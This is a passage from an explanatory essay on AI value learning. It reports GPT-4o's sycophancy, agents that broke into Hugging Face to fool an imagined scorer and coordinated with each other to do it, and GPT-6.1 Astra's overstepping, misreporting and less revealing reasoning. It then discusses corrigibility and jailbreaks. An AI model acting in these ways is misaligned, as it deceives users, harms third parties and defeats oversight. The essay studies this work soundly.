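| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The main signal scores the candid answer higher in both rows, but in the second row training favours flattery. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights. The company called its explanation an early assessment.

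Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and it did well. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the responses of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

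The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. A user who enjoys hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up both in training and in the test. If the business fails six months later, neither records it. The expert testers had no measurements, but they judged the model by something other than whether they enjoyed its answers.

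OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation, before restoring the earlier version of the model. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block future releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should be a better proxy than an immediate thumbs-up, but it still measures approval, and people can stay satisfied for years with an adviser who never contradicts them.

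The incident is good evidence that, in a system used by millions of people, the responses that won approval were not always the ones that benefited users. It is weaker evidence about what GPT-4o represented. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which suggests that a concept of approval guided the model. But training could also have made agreeable phrases more likely without any such concept. Researchers could test this by telling the model that a particular user dislikes praise. A model guided by a concept of approval should become blunter, while one that had only learned to produce agreeable phrases might not. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a test like this.

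### Values in ordinary conversations

The GPT-4o case concerns one failure, while *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examines the values that Anthropic's assistant, Claude, expresses in everyday use. The researchers started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, about nine in ten of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on judgment than on facts.

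To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations and write short labels for the values in Claude's answers. They counted any normative consideration that seemed to influence an answer, even if Claude didn't state it. For example, if someone complained that their job wasn't the role they had expected, advice to reshape the role could count as valuing "personal agency". They counted users' values only when users stated them explicitly.

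The analysis produced 3,307 different labels for Claude's values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Three-quarters of the labels each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. The users' stated values were more evenly spread, with authenticity the most common at 3.8%.

Many of the rarer values depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology. To measure these associations, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value and a task occurred together (O) with how often they would do so by chance (E):

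r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p) × (1 − q))

Here p and q are the shares of all conversations that contain the value and the task, and the researchers treated an r above 4.33 as significant. Suppose that in 100,000 conversations, a value appears in 1% and a task in 2%. We would expect them to appear together 20 times by chance. If they appear together 60 times, r is about 9, well above the threshold, but the value still appears in only 3% of the conversations about that task. A strong association therefore doesn't mean that Claude usually expresses the value in that context.

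The researchers also classified how Claude responded to users' values. In 64.3% of conversations there was a value to respond to. Claude supported it in about two-thirds of those cases and resisted it in about 8%. Strong resistance occurred mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content, and the values they expressed included "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism".

When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same value as the user 20.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted them. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic. The frequency alone isn't enough to tell, because it can include both harmless matches, such as giving a clear answer to a user who values clarity, and matches that could harm the user, such as agreeing that a reckless plan is "authentic".

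A more serious limit is that a Claude model did the labelling. Developers train Claude to be helpful, so it may apply the label "helpfulness" too readily. Human reviewers agreed that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, which makes gross errors unlikely. But a reviewer and a model can make the same mistake. If the coding assistant answered with a polished page that didn't fix the bug, both might reasonably label it "helpfulness", "clarity" and "thoroughness".

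Huang and colleagues define values by what appears in the model's answers and make no claim about its internal properties. Their results are strong evidence about how Claude usually presents itself, but do not show whether a concept of helpfulness produces the answers that look helpful.

### Comparing conduct with a written target

Observers can judge a deployed system against its developer's published principles rather than against raters' choices. Anthropic trains its models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Huang and colleagues found that many of their labels fitted these principles, such as "accessibility" under helpfulness, "child safety" under harmlessness and "historical accuracy" under honesty. This is some evidence that training worked as intended. But almost any respectable value would fit one of these three broad headings, so the comparison would detect only fairly large departures.

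The GPT-4o update failed by the standard of OpenAI's Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Without a written standard, someone could have argued that the update succeeded, since the users who tried it liked it. No required test checked for sycophancy, so the Model Spec didn't prevent the release, even though some of the expert testers knew it well. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests.

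A written target also makes it clearer whose version of the concept is the standard. In this case, OpenAI used its own version and overruled the users who had pressed thumbs-up. But it said in its first account that a single default personality couldn't capture the preferences of 500 million weekly users, and it promised them more control over how the model behaves.

A written target is hardest to apply when its principles conflict. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to be supportive and honest, and most requests allow an assistant to be both, but when someone describes a bad plan, the assistant has to give one priority. Liu and colleagues created conflicts like this to measure which values from Anthropic's constitution a model favoured. Such conflicts are less frequent in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues found that Claude stated its values more openly when it resisted or reframed a user's values, and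 that the values it stated were often ethical or intellectual, such as "harm prevention" and "intellectual honesty". The small share of conversations in which Claude disagrees may therefore reveal more about its priorities than the rest.

### Agents that pursued the scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether AI systems can exploit security flaws. It then let three outside researchers study about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Two of the researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

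Each task named a flaw that the agent had to use, and the instructions said that any other method would fail. But the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They thought an automated scorer would read the record of their work to check that they had used the right flaw, so they looked for ways to fool it, and that search led to the break-in.

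The investigators had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records was the main reason for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

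The agents were wrong about OpenAI's scorer, which didn't read their records. They had already worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any of the tasks, so they could have gotten perfect scores by submitting those answers. Their conduct therefore depended on what they believed about the grading, and acting on that belief didn't raise their actual scores. Wanting a high score doesn't fully explain their conduct either, because some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others.

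The evidence that the system contained the intended concept is stronger here than in GPT-4o's case. An agent that tries to make cheating look like a legitimate solution must have some idea of what a legitimate solution is. Many agents also wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task. One acknowledged this but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The concept was apparently present but rarely guided what the agents did. However, one agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. The agent that had proposed the email accepted the veto.

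This reading relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out some of what caused their actions. It also relies heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the investigators used to search the records. Wijk and colleagues found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The other, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, accounted for about 95% of the agents.

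The investigation didn't cover how training produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to check whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded it. The laboratory experiments on cheating make that explanation plausible, but nobody can confirm it from the agents' behaviour alone.

### Finishing the task and staying within bounds

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that it was worse than its predecessor in both respects. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes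 went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its bounds and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult. Suppose the coding assistant traces a crash to a shared file that it has no permission to edit. A lazy assistant gives up, and an overreaching one edits the file. The user probably wants it to explain the problem and ask. If training rewards only programs that run, editing the file earns more reward than asking.

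GPT-6.1 Astra might have represented the limits of its permission poorly, or represented them well but given more weight to finishing the task. The reasons OpenAI gave fit both explanations. Tests of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, support the second explanation for that model. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

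In those simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was given a smaller set of tests. The increase may overstate the change in the models' values, since completing an attack requires skill as well as willingness. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and said the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour.

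OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports an improvement on more ordinary work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be correct, because a model might overstep less often in routine work and still go further when a test gives it a strong reason and the opportunity to attack something. The overview also says that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which would make it harder to learn a model's aims from that reasoning.

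### How often things go wrong

Most of the everyday conduct in these sources is close to what the developers wanted. Huang and colleagues found undesirable values such as "dominance" and "amorality", but each appeared in fewer than 0.16% of cases and most appeared in about 0.01%, or roughly 31 conversations in their sample. Some of these cases may have involved users who deliberately bypassed Claude's training. The true figures could be higher, because the researchers' privacy rules removed any label that occurred in only a few conversations.

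A failure rate also depends on which cases we count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. If there were 20,000 agents, that is 3.5%. About 1,200 agents used the message board where agents organised the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that 533 of them were active on it as the attack grew, and that more than 90% of those joined in. The lower figure measures how often the whole chain of events occurred, and the higher one how often agents joined in once they were in that situation. Neither figure predicts how often an assistant would misbehave in ordinary use.

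OpenAI's overview compares GPT-6 Astra with the previous model but gives no rate. Half as many flags could mean a fall from 2,000 to 1,000 in the 54,000 tasks, or from two to one. Even a low rate can matter for a popular product. With 500 million weekly users, a fault that affected one person in 10,000 each week would affect 50,000 people.

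## How close a learned value concept must be to the intended one

Developers can tolerate a rare fault in a coding assistant if they can find it and retrain the model. They would have less room for error with a system that made most of society's important decisions and couldn't be changed. Researchers disagree about how accurate such a system's value concept would have to be. Some think even a small error could be disastrous. Others think an approximately correct concept would lead to a good future, or at least to one that people could keep improving.

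### Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for the pessimistic view in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He thought that unless the goals shaping the future inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth". He would have been happy with an unfamiliar future, such as a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he expected a future without human values to be dull, like a universe filled with paperclips.

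Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values that never tired of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feelings of discovery and friendship without caring whether they are about anything real, so it would produce the feelings without the discoveries or the friends. A third might value everything except conscious experience and make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, although he wasn't sure this was possible. He claimed that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

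Yudkowsky thinks evolution happened to make people want variety for its own sake, and that most possible goal-directed systems would lack that desire. Trying new things is useful for almost any goal, but only up to a point. Suppose you will eat out a thousand times in the same city and care only about the food. You should try many restaurants at first. Eventually, the chance of finding a better one no longer justifies the risk of a worse meal, and you should go to your favourite every night. People don't do this, because they want variety as well as good food.

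Even a very intelligent system might not notice that its values were wrong and change them, because it could judge them only by those same values. By that standard, the endless repetition would be a good outcome.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted goods gives this argument some support, but only when the goods compete for resources and people can't do without the omitted one.

### Whether learning makes the same kind of mistake

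In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace questions how well modern AI fits Yudkowsky's examples, in which someone writes down what people value and forgets an item. Modern systems learn from data instead. Someone describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a network trained on photographs usually produces something very facelike, though imperfect. Grace expects learned values to be wrong in a similarly mild way. She also thinks a written description might come close to what people value if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

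The faces comparison is good evidence that networks can learn complicated concepts from examples, but weaker evidence that these concepts remain accurate when a system searches for whatever scores highest on them. A face-generating network is trained to produce typical faces, while a system that optimises for "facelikeness" looks for the image with the highest score, which may not look like a face at all. One reader replied to Grace that a maximiser would find and exploit the bugs in its model of human morality. Gao and colleagues saw something like this with their riddle, when a wider search replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

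Grace also objects that the examples assume an AI system takes over suddenly and keeps the same values forever. If its influence grows gradually and people can still modify it, the outcome depends on how quickly they correct its errors compared with how quickly its influence grows. Suppose the harm is proportional to its influence multiplied by its error, and its influence doubles every year. If people remove 60% of the remaining error each year, the harm falls by 20% a year. If they remove only 40%, it rises by 20%. Grace doesn't give figures like these, but she thinks the relative speeds are an empirical question.

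She points out that the world already contains corporations and political processes whose aims differ from those of most people. Laws and social pressure keep them partly under control, and she isn't convinced that imperfect AI systems would be worse. The comparison is reassuring only if these controls work as quickly on AI systems as they do on corporations.

### Fragile to which errors, and in which systems

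Calling a learned concept "slightly wrong" assumes some way of measuring its distance from the intended one. For example, adding "not" to a written rule changes only a few characters but reverses the rule. Participants in the discussion of Grace's post pointed out that two concepts can be close to a person but far apart in a network's representation. Because the two measures can differ, an error that is small by the network's measure could be large by ours.

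One suggestion is to treat fragility as a kind of sensitivity, meaning how much worse the outcome gets when we change the values that steer it. This depends on which values we change and on what the system can do. A quantiliser, which picks at random from the better options, is less likely than a maximiser to turn the same flawed concept into a disaster.

A simple approximation shows why both matter. Near the best possible outcome, moving a distance d away from it costs about

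½ × c × d²

where c measures how sharply value falls in that direction. Suppose c is 1 for the colour of the streetlights and 100 for the variety in people's lives. If a system gets each of them wrong by one unit, the first mistake costs 0.5 and the second costs 50. A system that controls only the streetlights can't do much damage, even if its idea of a good life is equally mistaken. The approximation works only for small departures, though, and strong optimisation can produce very large ones.

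Yudkowsky and Grace could agree about how inaccurate a concept is and still disagree about what would result, because he is thinking of a force that steers the whole future and she is thinking mostly of systems that people can keep changing.

Yudkowsky's claim doesn't depend on a particular AI design. A future that people would consider good uses a lot of resources, and most goals would be better served by using those resources for something else. There is little reason to expect such a future unless something steers towards what people value. Dividing power among several AI systems wouldn't obviously help. One might fill its share of the universe with paperclips and another with staples. Competition could stop each system from optimising as hard as it otherwise would, but it isn't clear why that would produce a future that people value.

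### Whether people would meet the same standard

According to Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024), readers of Yudkowsky tend to conclude that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values usually leads somewhere worthless or horrible. The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has seen is based on extremal Goodhart, the idea that the right values and slightly wrong ones may agree about familiar options but not about extreme ones. An outcome that is perfect by the wrong values might then be no better, by the right values, than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, since it needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down.

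Carlsmith also asks whether the argument applies to people. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant experiences inside a machine, both futures that Yudkowsky considers ruined. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday decisions, but with complete control of the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Carlsmith cites the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then run to opposite ends of the region.

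If any small difference in values were enough to make a future worthless, each of us would have to consider almost everyone else's ideal future worthless. We would even have to distrust our future selves, since reading a book might change our values slightly. Carlsmith thinks this conclusion should make us suspicious of the premises. He believes many people, given the power to optimise the universe, would create something far better than paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are tolerable, and differences between people might suggest which errors in an AI system are tolerable too. This evidence is limited, because nobody has ever had that much power.

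People's values might also converge if they thought about them long enough, but this is a separate question from fragility. Two people could start with different opinions and end up with identical values, even if any remaining difference would have been disastrous. Or they might never fully agree but still regard each other's ideal futures as nearly as good as their own. Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. Yudkowsky has argued that false beliefs get corrected when predictions based on them fail, but that nothing similar corrects a system's basic values. Carlsmith replies that this is just as true of people.

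An AI that maximises paperclips may also be a misleading comparison for an AI assistant. An assistant might try to be helpful, harmless and honest but have a slightly wrong concept of each. For example, its concept of honesty might forbid false statements but allow it to leave out important facts. In ordinary work it would behave almost exactly as its designers intended, but if it controlled a country's news supply, it could mislead everyone without lying. Even mild optimisation for paperclips would produce very little that people value, whereas this assistant might do serious harm only if it had a great deal of power or faced unusual circumstances. Nobody has worked out how much optimisation would lead it to do serious harm.

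### What Barnett claimed about GPT-4

GPT-4 seemed to know a great deal about human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that it should make MIRI's researchers think alignment was easier than they had expected. He didn't claim that MIRI's researchers had expected AI systems to fail to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about those values.

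Barnett's claim was about the value identification problem, which is how to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones well enough for a machine to use. A system that merely understands values doesn't solve this problem, because it might lie about what it knows or refuse to answer. But anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get a readable answer, and Barnett thought its answers were approaching those of an average person. He expected later models that could handle images and other data to provide an adequate "human value function". Getting an AI system to care about maximising that function would be a further problem, and he took no firm position on its difficulty.

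Barnett used MIRI's own examples to show that it had considered value identification difficult. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be outside a building, and a genie throws her out of it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4 could easily tell that the mother should be unharmed and the room should stay dry.

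One objection is that a safe value function would need to be much better than an average person's judgment. Barnett replied that the genie in Yudkowsky's story only needed to know what the person making the wish wanted, and that Yudkowsky had described the relevant judgments as already in that person's brain. Barnett concluded that the complexity of human values is a good reason to have machines learn them instead of writing them by hand, but is little evidence about whether alignment is hard once machines do learn them.

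### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger accepted that GPT-4 could answer such questions but denied that this changed much. In the discussion below *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that getting human values into an AI system's preferences is "different from getting it into the AI's predictive model". He had emphasised that values are complex because a complex target is harder to put into the preferences without mistakes. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them, but the lack of them isn't why it doesn't work.

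Bensinger quoted an older MIRI paper on value learning to show that MIRI had held this view before GPT-4. According to its abstract, a machine clever enough to work out what its designers wanted might still do something else. When he asked for concrete ways language models would make superintelligence safer, someone suggested having AI systems write out their reasoning so that people could read it. Bensinger agreed that language models opened up some research directions, but not that they solved a major part of the problem. Researchers have since used such written reasoning, with the limits already described, including in the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

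Soares had written that most of the problem was "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all". In the discussion, he added that value identification was harder than Barnett's examples suggested. A model may know what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but Soares thought the hard part was finding concepts that still lead to good outcomes when a far more capable system optimises for them. He didn't think ordinary people could supply these concepts directly either.

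Barnett responded that GPT-4 could nearly match whatever ordinary people could do, and he asked for a specific task on which future models would fail. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 wouldn't come up with the idea of asking a superintelligence to work out what people would want after careful reflection. He admitted that this prediction was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind, so even a clear result would not settle the disagreement.

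Other participants asked whether a language model could make the target simpler. Designers could write a short instruction such as "ask GPT what is good", and the AI system's preferences would no longer need to contain all the detail. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is also a short instruction. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a stranger would be slow and know little about the situation, while a language model could be part of the system and share its information. But with either instruction, designers would still need a way to make the system follow the advice.

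Another comment in the discussion pointed out that a better model of the world makes the intended goal easier to specify, but also makes its substitutes easier to specify. Suppose each additional bit of information needed to specify a goal halves the chance that training finds it. If the intended goal takes 1,000 bits and a substitute takes 980, training is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to find the substitute. With a better model, the goals might take only 40 and 20 bits, but the ratio would be the same. Real training doesn't follow such a simple rule, but in this example, knowing more about values helps only if it makes the intended goal simpler relative to substitutes that do equally well in training.

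Some participants asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 was only predicting human preferences and had none of its own. Researchers have since changed models' decisions by altering value directions, and a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's conduct on many subjects, so it seems too strong to say that a trained assistant only predicts preferences. But many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and still took part. This supports both Barnett's claim that models can make readable judgments about what is acceptable and his critics' claim that such judgments needn't control what a system does.

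### The comparison with evolution

MIRI's researchers often use human evolution to explain how a system could understand its makers' aims without sharing them. In a passage that Barnett quotes, they point out that people can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without deciding that contraception is wrong. Natural selection favoured desires that led to reproduction in the past, and people kept those desires after contraception let them have sex without reproducing. Likewise, an AI system could learn exactly why its developers rewarded certain answers and still pursue something that was only correlated with those rewards.

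The comparison with evolution also came up in the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. The philosopher Will MacAskill, whose review of the book drew a reply from Bensinger, thought the comparison was informative but of limited value. The most basic difference is that evolution had no target, while developers have one and can test a system and change its training when it goes wrong. This makes a good result more likely than the comparison suggests, but only for mistakes that developers can detect. OpenAI's developers had a written policy against sycophancy and still released a flattering version of GPT-4o.

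### What people say they value and what they would value on reflection

One commenter thought Barnett and his critics were talking past each other because they meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in various situations. MIRI's researchers meant something closer to what people would value after long and careful reflection. Yudkowsky calls his version of this coherent extrapolated volition.

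GPT-4 does well when judged against what people say, but so does a random person. Working out what people would value on reflection could require new moral ideas and arguments. The commenter thought that coming up with these was about as difficult as making original scientific discoveries, and well beyond GPT-4. The commenter also wasn't sure that the reflective standard was coherent, because people might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first, and someone would have to decide which kinds of reflection count.

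The smoker in de Font-Reaulx's example shows how the two standards can conflict. He says he wants a cigarette, but he wouldn't want one if he knew the risks. An assistant that gives him the cigarette meets the first standard but fails the second. If it refuses, it overrules what he says he wants in favor of what a hypothetical, better-informed version of him would want.

Barnett agreed that the full reflective standard was more demanding, but he didn't think every system had to meet it. Yudkowsky had himself recommended starting with AI systems that carry out limited tasks. To cure cancer safely, for instance, a system must rule out methods that kill the patients, but it doesn't need a complete account of the good life. Barnett also quoted Yudkowsky as saying that his pessimism was about whether current techniques could reliably produce a powerful system that wouldn't kill everyone, not about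 achieving perfect goals.

The dispute over standards therefore matters less for near-term systems. By either standard, people want the bug fixed and the patients alive. The dispute matters more for a system that will make decisions for centuries, because faithfully following what people say today might preserve their current mistakes.

### Jailbreaks as evidence

In the discussion of Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik wrote that current language models do care about people's preferences, and that the question is whether a powerful system would do so robustly. It would have to generalise correctly instead of seeking approval, have no other goals that interfered, and keep its values under much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models resist jailbreaks without separate input or output filters.

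Jailbreaks are relevant because the people who write them are searching for a model's weak points. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of a certain kind of harmful request. An ordinary test with a few hundred prompts might find nothing wrong. But if an attacker makes a thousand independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If a person with a list of prompts can get around a model's values, an attacker who learns from each failure will probably do better, and a much more capable search might find larger gaps. A filter might block the harmful answer before anyone sees it, but it would not make the model's own judgment more reliable.

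A model that can be jailbroken may still have the right concept of harm. It may recognise that a request is harmful and comply because its tendency to follow instructions is stronger. People also make exceptions to their values when a skilled manipulator pressures them, and we don't usually conclude that they never understood those values. Jailbreaks are therefore better evidence about whether a concept reliably guides a model's behaviour than about whether the model has the concept.

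A jailbreak also requires someone who wants the model to fail, and a system that makes its own plans has no obvious reason to look for prompts that would mislead it. But over-optimisation can exploit a reward model's mistakes without a human attacker, and Siththaranjan and colleagues' tests on jailbreak prompts suggest that such mistakes exist.

### Systems that accept correction

Paul Christiano, who helped formulate the SmartVault problem, argues for a more forgiving standard. A roughly correct concept of what people want should include their wish to stay in control of the system and fix its mistakes. A system acting on that concept would tell them about problems, ask before doing anything irreversible, and let them change it. Each correction would bring it closer to what they want and make it better at accepting correction, so its designers wouldn't have to describe an ideal future before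 switching it on.

This would handle the boredom example fairly easily. The system might propose one perfect experience repeated forever, but people would say they hated the idea, and the system would drop it. The argument also supports Grace's hope that people can correct AI systems faster than those systems gain influence.

If people plan to correct an approximate value concept later, the part that governs accepting correction must be right from the beginning. Suppose a system has learned to accept correction unless it is certain that the correction would do harm. It would accept most corrections but resist when it was both confident and wrong, which is when people would need to correct it. A system that accepts correction only as a way to learn from people would have a similar problem. Once it concluded that it had nothing more to learn, it would have no reason to let them change it.

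How fragile value is affects both how bad an imperfect system's ideal future would be for us and how willing the system would be to accept correction. If slightly different values lead to very different ideal futures, the future people want may be nearly worthless by the system's standards. The system would then have a strong reason to stop people from changing its values. If value is not fragile, the system has less to gain by resisting, and one with several kinds of values might be content with a future that people control.

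Yudkowsky sees correctable systems as an alternative to systems that want exactly what people would want on reflection. He doesn't think they would be easy to build, because power is useful for almost any goal, and a correctable system would have to give it up when asked. Carlsmith quotes him describing an AI that "somehow fails to kill us and take over the galaxies" despite having an incentive to.

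Participants in the Barnett discussion also disagreed about whether language models could learn the right concept of correction from text. One argued that ideas such as having a low impact on the world, or optimising only mildly, aren't part of everyday life and so aren't in the training data. Another replied that people talk about these ideas often enough, and that accepting correction is mostly an elaboration of continuing to do what certain people say. Stopping when asked is a familiar idea, but it is less clear that everyday examples would teach a system to stop when it could prevent anyone from asking.

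People must also notice a mistake before they can correct it. When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training, the model responded to the feedback and became worse. A system could accept every correction and still drift from what people want if the corrections reward the wrong things.

### Four tests for counting as the intended target

These arguments use at least four different tests of whether a system's concept is close enough to the intended one. The table applies them to the coding assistant, whose designers want code that works:

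| Test | What the assistant must do | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in ordinary cases | Usually prefer working code to a polished page that misses the bug | Barnett |
| Agreement in novel cases | Still prefer working code in programs unlike those in its training | Grace, in her comparison with faces |
| Agreement under strong optimisation | Give its highest score to an answer that works, however many answers it searches | Yudkowsky and Soares |
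| Readiness to be corrected | Help the user find its mistakes and accept changes to its judgment | Christiano, and Grace in her argument about speed |

A system can pass a difficult test of judgment and fail an easier test of whether it accepts correction. If the user checks every answer, an assistant that makes frequent mistakes but accepts every correction could be safer than one that has excellent judgment but resists being changed.

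The test of strong optimisation is better understood as a test of whether it would be safe to give a system unlimited power. It is a poor way to decide whether the system has human values at all. If Carlsmith's worry about human differences is justified, most people would fail the test by one another's standards, although they clearly have human values. Yudkowsky can therefore accept that a model has a good concept of harm and still think that letting it run the world would be a catastrophe.

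Burge's patient wrongly believes he has arthritis in his thigh. His willingness to be corrected comes closest to explaining why he still seems to share his doctor's concept of arthritis, since he treats the doctor's answer as relevant to what he meant. An assistant that responded to corrections this way would have a better claim to be aiming at helpfulness than one that merely agreed with its users most of the time. But someone still has to decide whose corrections it should accept. A user might ask for code that the company's security team has forbidden, and the assistant can't defer to both.

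The tests also differ in how well researchers can carry them out. Benchmarks already measure agreement in ordinary cases. Testing agreement in novel cases requires someone who knows the right answer, and the SmartVault problem arises because people sometimes don't know it. Researchers can measure the effects of optimisation up to the strength they can apply, but must extrapolate beyond that. Developers can test whether a system accepts correction while they can still retrain it or shut it down. But a system that accepts correction because it has no choice would also pass, and might behave differently once it could refuse.
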